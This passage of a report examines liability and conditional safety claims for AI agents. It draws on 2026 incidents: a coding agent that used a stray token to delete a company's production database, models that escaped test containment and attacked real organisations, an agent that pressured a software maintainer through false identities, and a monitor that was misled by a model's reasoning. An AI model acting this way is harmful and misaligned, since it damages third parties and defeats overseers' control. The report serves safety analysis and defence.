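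Removing an approval step is much like removing the guard from a machine, and New York's highest court has decided several cases about machine guards. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The manufacturer knew that the employer used the machine this way, but the court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold.

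Two later cases limited that protection. Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986) concerned a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. The court left open the possibility of liability if the manufacturer had designed the forklift to work without the guard. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after the supermarket where he worked had removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard even when it isn't liable for the design. The jury assigned 5 per cent of the blame to the manufacturer and 95 per cent to the supermarket, before allowing for the worker's own share.

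The outcome for an agent could therefore depend on how the integrator removed the approval check. If the shop rewrote the harness to get around it, Robinson would favour the provider. If the shop used a documented setting called "skip approvals", the agent looks more like the forklift. Many other states give more weight to whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration, which would help a plaintiff if the provider had sold the setting as a feature.

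A provider that supplies only the model can also rely on the rule for component suppliers. Under the Restatement, such a supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration makes the finished product defective. Selling access to a model through a standard interface probably doesn't count as taking part, but sending engineers to help the shop connect the agent to its production database might. Help that makes a deployment safer can therefore also increase the provider's legal exposure.

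None of this helps the shop with the lost table much, because most states don't let a business use product liability to recover purely financial losses when a product fails to work properly. They leave such losses to contract law. The shop might argue that the table was separate property that the agent damaged, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so a stated limit remains relevant.

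### Whether software is a product

All these rules assume that an agent is a product, but American courts have not settled whether it is. The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in deciding whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

A federal judge in Florida went further towards treating AI as a product in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot. The judge let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

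Agents may be easier than chatbots to treat as products because their actions have direct effects. If an agent deletes data, the provider can't easily defend the deletion as the expression of an idea. But businesses usually buy access to a model as a service, and product liability traditionally doesn't cover services. If a court decided that an agent wasn't a product, the injured person could still sue for negligence but would have to prove that the provider failed to take reasonable care.

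The best-known American dispute about an agent's authority in 2026 concerned access to a website, not product liability. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a customer's behalf. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary order to keep the agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site, and Perplexity appealed. Customers had given the agent permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had not. On the judge's reasoning, a limit stated by a website's owner can matter legally even if the agent has a working password and its user's approval.

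### What contracts settle

Between the provider and the shop, the contract usually decides who pays. If the contract includes a usage policy that requires approval for deletions, the shop breaches it by switching off the approval step. Depending on the terms, the provider may then be able to suspend the shop's access, reject its claim for damages and require it to cover claims from others.

Contracts for business software also often cap the supplier's liability, commonly at about a year's fees. Suppose the shop pays $60,000 a year and loses $3 million when the table disappears. Under such a cap, it could recover only $60,000, even if it had followed every instruction and the provider was plainly at fault. For many integrators, the cap will matter more than the list of deployment conditions.

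The conditions matter more if the contract attaches a consequence to them. A provider could offer a higher liability cap to integrators that keep the approval step and can prove it from their logs. This would give them a financial reason to comply and show how confident the provider is in its own safety claim.

A contract can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. If the photo app deletes a customer's albums, the shop's agreement with the provider doesn't affect the customer's claim against either of them. Under the new directive, a company can't exclude its liability to an injured person even in a contract with that person. Under the US Restatement, a seller's disclaimer similarly can't block a product liability claim for physical injury.

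The contract determines who bears the loss after the customer has been paid. Under it, the provider may be entitled to recover the full amount from the shop because the shop removed the approval step. But the provider can recover only what the shop is able to pay. If claims from thousands of customers bankrupt the shop, the provider may have to bear losses that the contract assigned to the shop. A provider that relies on such a clause therefore has reason to check whether the businesses it supplies are insured.

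### A limit as evidence of foresight

A written limit can also count against its author. A provider that writes "never let the agent delete data without approval" has recorded that it knew the agent might delete the wrong data. If the provider also knew from its logs that many customers ignored the instruction, a plaintiff could use both facts to argue that the misuse was foreseeable and that the provider should have changed the design.

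A provider would gain little by leaving the limit unstated. Under both European and American law, courts consider what a reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen, so the provider can't avoid liability by claiming that it never thought about the problem. The plaintiff could also argue that the provider failed to warn, and the provider would lose its best evidence for blaming the integrator's design.

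American courts make an exception for safety measures added after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use them to prove that the product was defective or that the manufacturer was negligent. In the earlier example, the shop's provider added a seventh condition, review of every changed deployment script, after a script had wiped a live table. The shop couldn't use the new condition to prove that the old version was defective. But the rule wouldn't stop the next customer who lost a table the same way from using it, because the condition would have been in the manual before that accident.

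## What happens when an agent gets more authority than the claim assumed

When a limit fails, the online shop has to decide whether the agent may continue, and it needs to know what anyone can still claim about the risk. This is more urgent than settling who pays for a lost customer table.

In principle, a conditional claim doesn't apply once a condition fails, and it is false if harm happens too often while all the conditions hold. Real cases from 2026 are harder to classify, often because the provider had published no claim about the harm, nobody knew that a condition had failed, or the agent had helped break it.

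### A token in an unrelated file

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held live data. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used the token to send the deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud host.

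PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes, and that Railway offers no narrower kind. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that tokens limited to a single project did exist. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted at once. Railway later recovered the data and extended the delay to that interface.

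Three of the shop's six original conditions would have failed here. The agent had access to a file containing a production credential (A2), nobody approved the deletion (A3), and the agent could reach an outside server (A4). The condition on tools (A1) would have held, because the agent never used a database tool. An integrator that checked only which database its tools connect to would have found nothing wrong.

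PocketOS knew where the token was and Railway knew what such tokens could do, but neither company knew both. Anyone with both facts could have spotted the danger in a minute. Cursor's software carried out the agent's command, and could have stopped it only by recognising it as destructive. Anthropic had the least to go on beforehand, because a model provider sees a token only when it passes through the model.

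The loss of PocketOS's database does not show that Anthropic's safety claim for Opus 4.6 was false, because that claim concerned a different harm. Reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from its misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", and lost car bookings are far from a catastrophe. Anthropic had given PocketOS no figure for the risk of losing a database, so there was no claim about that risk to be refuted or to lapse. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that "can stop" actions that might destroy production environments. That statement is closer to the harm, but "can" is a weak commitment, and the statement gives no rate or list of conditions.

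When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the written rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The incident still supports Reavis's warning about unenforced policies.

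METR had added that its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is weaker evidence if incidents can go unnoticed. An early version of the same model had already broken into real systems during a test in January, and nobody found out until August.

### A network left open by mistake

That January test was one of four incidents with the same cause. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The first search missed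 the January incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company and find a piece of secret information. The prompt said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Some of the models then attacked real organisations, one of which shared its name with the fictional target. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

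The condition on network access failed, and Anthropic had a claim that depended on it. Anthropic runs such tests without its usual safeguards, which it says "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This makes containment necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee that a contained test is safe. These tests weren't contained, so the incidents don't contradict the claim.

Neither company knew the connection was open, though both could have known. Anthropic lists several measures that would have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live. It later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

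But the mistake also tested something that no condition covered, which is how the models behave when containment fails. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that view in September. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them:

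- Mythos 5 became readier to acknowledge possible harm when the signs of a real network were clearer, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
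- An internal research model had stopped by itself on realising that its target was real. In most of the restarted runs it carried on, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says its claims about what the models believed were too strong to base on what they wrote. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. So even if Anthropic correctly said that the containment condition had failed, it would still have to accept that its models were less safe without containment than it had thought.

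OpenAI's case differs because its models broke the "no internet" condition themselves, getting out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. A provider can't excuse harm from such a breach by pointing out that the condition no longer held. A well-written claim would therefore count any breach the agent causes as the agent's failure, and excuse the provider only when people or other systems cause the breach. Under that rule, the integrator is responsible for the token in the PocketOS case, since the token was already within reach before the agent went looking for one.

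### Internet access allowed on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The Institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and used models whose cyber classifiers were switched off, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

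The Institute found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the agents' actions had limited effects. It saw only a small number of events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely they are elsewhere or when the agents understood that their actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, which may have led it to look for one outside them. Other agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because the Institute hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction.

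Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate for this set-up could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent, and even that range assumes that the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages that offered to cooperate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Open internet access had allowed information to carry over between separate runs. An integrator that relaxes one limit therefore has to check which of its other limits depended on it. At the shop, opening the firewall could also undo the condition that nothing carries over between sessions.

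Everyone involved knew the settings, so no condition on them failed unnoticed. The developers' claims about their publicly available models didn't apply, since the public gets those models with the classifiers on. However, the Institute's earlier judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk had failed. It had made that judgement with previous generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved. The judgement depended on an unwritten condition about how capable the model was. A claim about permissions should therefore also name the model, and stop applying when a more capable model gets the same permissions.

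Outside investigators may still change this picture. The Institute planned an independent review by METR. For its own four incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff, with an option to extend. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different subject. The reviewers worked only from the August risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have since gained much wider access for safety reviews.

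### Assumptions turned into terms of access

After the incidents Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them with a set of practices that every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards has to commit to:

- The test runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
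- The partner first has the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution.
- Every prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope.
- A monitor that has been given the scope watches the run live. If the agent goes outside it, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Before July, Anthropic assumed that the network was closed. Now the partner has to check that it is. Tests that need the internet can be an exception, but only if Anthropic and the partner first determine that they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

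In the practices, Anthropic also asks that prompts state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A false statement of fact gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The shop could easily make this error by telling its agent "you are connected to the test database" when a wrong setting has connected it to the live one. The agent would then have reason to think the real customer records were test data. The instruction "Work only on the test database, and stop if you see real customer records" would still apply if the setting were wrong.

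Anthropic can enforce terms like these because it has few testing partners and can withhold the model from any of them. The terms don't apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5. Anthropic says this is because its released models keep their cyber classifiers, and because cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, since they reward persistence and run many thousands of times. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the three main incidents and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

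The exemption is reasonable for cyberattacks, but it doesn't protect a company like PocketOS. Cyber classifiers don't look for excess authority, and no term of access requires customers to search their files for stray tokens. Anthropic couldn't inspect every customer. It could more easily agree on terms with the makers of popular harnesses, since there are far fewer of them and each one's defaults affect many customers. Customers with access to Mythos 5 fall in between, because they use it without cyber safeguards for their own work. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing practices for them.

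### Four responses to a breach

Once a condition has failed, the shop and its provider can respond in four ways:

| Response | Who does the work | What the shop can claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim lapses | Whoever restores the condition | Nothing until then | The shop has no figure for the run in progress |
| A fallback claim applies | The provider, in advance | A higher risk figure | The same event may break the fallback's conditions |
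| The integrator makes a new case | The shop | A figure for its own set-up | It takes time and skill that many integrators lack |
| The provider retests | The provider | A new figure for the changed set-up | It is slow, and the model may change first |

A safety claim stops applying as soon as its condition fails, even if no one notices. The containment claim did not cover any run in Irregular's misconfigured environments, including the harmless ones, although Anthropic believed for months that it did. Restoring the condition may not be enough to make the claim apply again. By the time the shop removes a production password from the agent's session, the agent may have copied it into a file or edited a script that will run overnight. The shop should also change the password, start from a fresh workspace and review everything the agent did while it had the password.

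When a change is meant to last, the integrator should make a new case. If the shop wants its agent to repair live tables every week, it should argue for that arrangement openly instead of breaching A2 each time. The Institute has moved in this direction and now requires its staff to justify internet access.

Retesting makes most sense for breaches that many customers share. Anthropic built a simulated test modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't provide a figure for real networks, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Retesting is also far too slow for a breach in progress, because the shop's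 provider would need another 30,000 clean runs to support a claim of one in 10,000 for the changed set-up.

### A two-tier claim for the coding agent

A fallback claim is the only response that gives the shop a figure straight away, so the provider has to write and test it before anything goes wrong. For the shop's coding agent, with its seven limits, it could look like this (the numbers are invented):

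*Tier 1. If all seven limits hold, at most one run in 10,000 permanently loses or leaks live customer data.*

*Tier 2. If the agent gains access to the live database, but limits 3 to 7 and two further limits hold, at most one run in 500 does so.*

The two further limits are:

- The database keeps every deleted or overwritten record for 48 hours, and no credential within the agent's reach can shorten that period.
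- A program outside the agent's control alerts a named person at the first login to the live database, and ends the run after ten minutes unless that person allows it to continue.

Tier 2 lasts until the end of the run. By then the shop must have restored limits 1 and 2, on tools and credentials, or no safety claim covers the next run. For any other breach, such as an open firewall, the provider makes no safety claim, and the shop should stop the agent as soon as it can without leaving a repair half finished.

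The figure of one in 500 combines permanent data loss and leaks. Suppose an agent with live access damages data in 2 per cent of runs, and the shop fails to recover the data in one of every 20 such cases, giving one permanent loss in 1,000 runs. Suppose leaks add another one in 1,000, for instance because the agent copies customer records into a code comment that outside contractors can read. To support the combined figure by testing, the provider would need about 1,500 clean runs with a live-style password within the agent's reach, a twentieth of the number for tier 1.

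A second tier can greatly reduce what is left unknown. With a condition failing in one run in 100 and no fallback, the ceiling on the overall risk was about 1.01 per cent. If nine out of ten of those breaches meet the conditions of tier 2, the ceiling is:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.009 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011

This is about 0.11 per cent, a ninth of the earlier ceiling. Roughly 90 per cent of it comes from the one run in 1,000 that neither tier covers, so the provider would gain more by covering another kind of breach than by improving the tier 2 figure.

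The calculation assumes that the fallback survives the event that triggers it. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as its data, and the agent deleted both with one command. Railway had its own copies elsewhere, but PocketOS couldn't count on them and waited more than a day to hear about them. The provider should therefore test tier 2 with the most powerful credential that could plausibly turn up in the shop's files, such as a token for its whole cloud account. Testing with a password that can only edit one table would make the fallback look safer than it is.

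Engineers may also read tier 2 as permission. Someone with a broken table at six in the evening may well decide that a risk of one in 500 is good enough. If one run in ten relied on tier 2, those runs alone could add a risk of one in 5,000, twice the tier 1 ceiling. At one run in 100, they would add at most one in 50,000. The provider could therefore limit how often a customer may rely on tier 2, and require a new case from anyone who exceeds the limit.

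### Who should notice a breach, and who should report it

The shop can use a fallback only if someone notices that the first set of conditions has failed. In the 2026 cases, that took anything from minutes to months:

| Case | Who noticed | How | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The customer | The live data had gone | Ten minutes at most |
| The Institute's tests | Its security team | General monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic | Up to three days |
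| The incidents Anthropic reported in July | Anthropic | It searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest |
| The January incident | Anthropic | It found overlooked transcripts while preparing files for METR | About seven months |

Live monitoring designed to catch these intrusions missed all of them. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion. Unlike breaches that destroy something, those that only expose data can go unnoticed for months.

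The fullest published division of these duties is in a companion report on agents by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It splits what this report calls the integrator into an agent developer, who builds the agent, and a deployer, who puts it to work. In the PocketOS case these were Cursor and PocketOS, with Anthropic as the model developer and Railway as the cloud platform. The main duties that bear on a breach are:

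- **Agent developers** build checks that run before each tool call and reveal attempts to gain extra privileges. They also build the logs.
- **Deployers** set the limits for their own setting, manage credentials throughout their life, and use alerts from the logs to respond to incidents.
- **Cloud platforms** provide isolated environments and tie credentials to them, so that a stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere.
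- **Model developers** signal material changes to a model, so that others know when to renew their approvals.

Whoever controls the environment in which an agent acts is responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary. That may be the deployer, the platform or both, so the two can disagree about who is responsible, as PocketOS and Railway did in public.

Bengio and colleagues want monitoring to run independently of the agent rather than rely on its reports, but they leave open who should operate it. Anthropic's experience supports independent monitoring. When it replayed the Mythos 5 incident to a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The Institute's alarm came from network traffic, which didn't include that reasoning. At the shop, a login record from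 the live database would be a better alarm than the agent's description of its actions.

Breaches need to be reported as well as noticed, but the companion report gives nobody an explicit duty to tell the model's provider about one. The main Singapore report lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its research priorities, but doesn't make it a rule. Without reports, a provider can't tell which breaches deserve a fallback claim. After PocketOS lost its data, Railway published an explanation and changed its product. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made such a statement at that point.

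A useful report from the shop could be short. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. The shop would add which limit failed, when it failed, when someone restored it, and what the agent did in between. The shop should send the report to the harness maker as well as the provider, because the harness maker may be able to prevent the same breach for everyone else. The provider should warn other integrators about any recurring breach.

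The shop has a reason not to report a breach, since the report would be a written record that it broke a condition and could hurt it in a legal dispute. A provider could offset this by making the report a condition of tier 2. A shop would keep the claim of one in 500 for that run if it reported the breach within a day, and would otherwise have no claim. It also helps if the provider isn't trying to assign blame. Anthropic says it approached its fixes as if it alone were responsible, although Irregular had built the environments.

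Public reports can lead other organisations to find breaches that private reports would not. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as the Institute. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.
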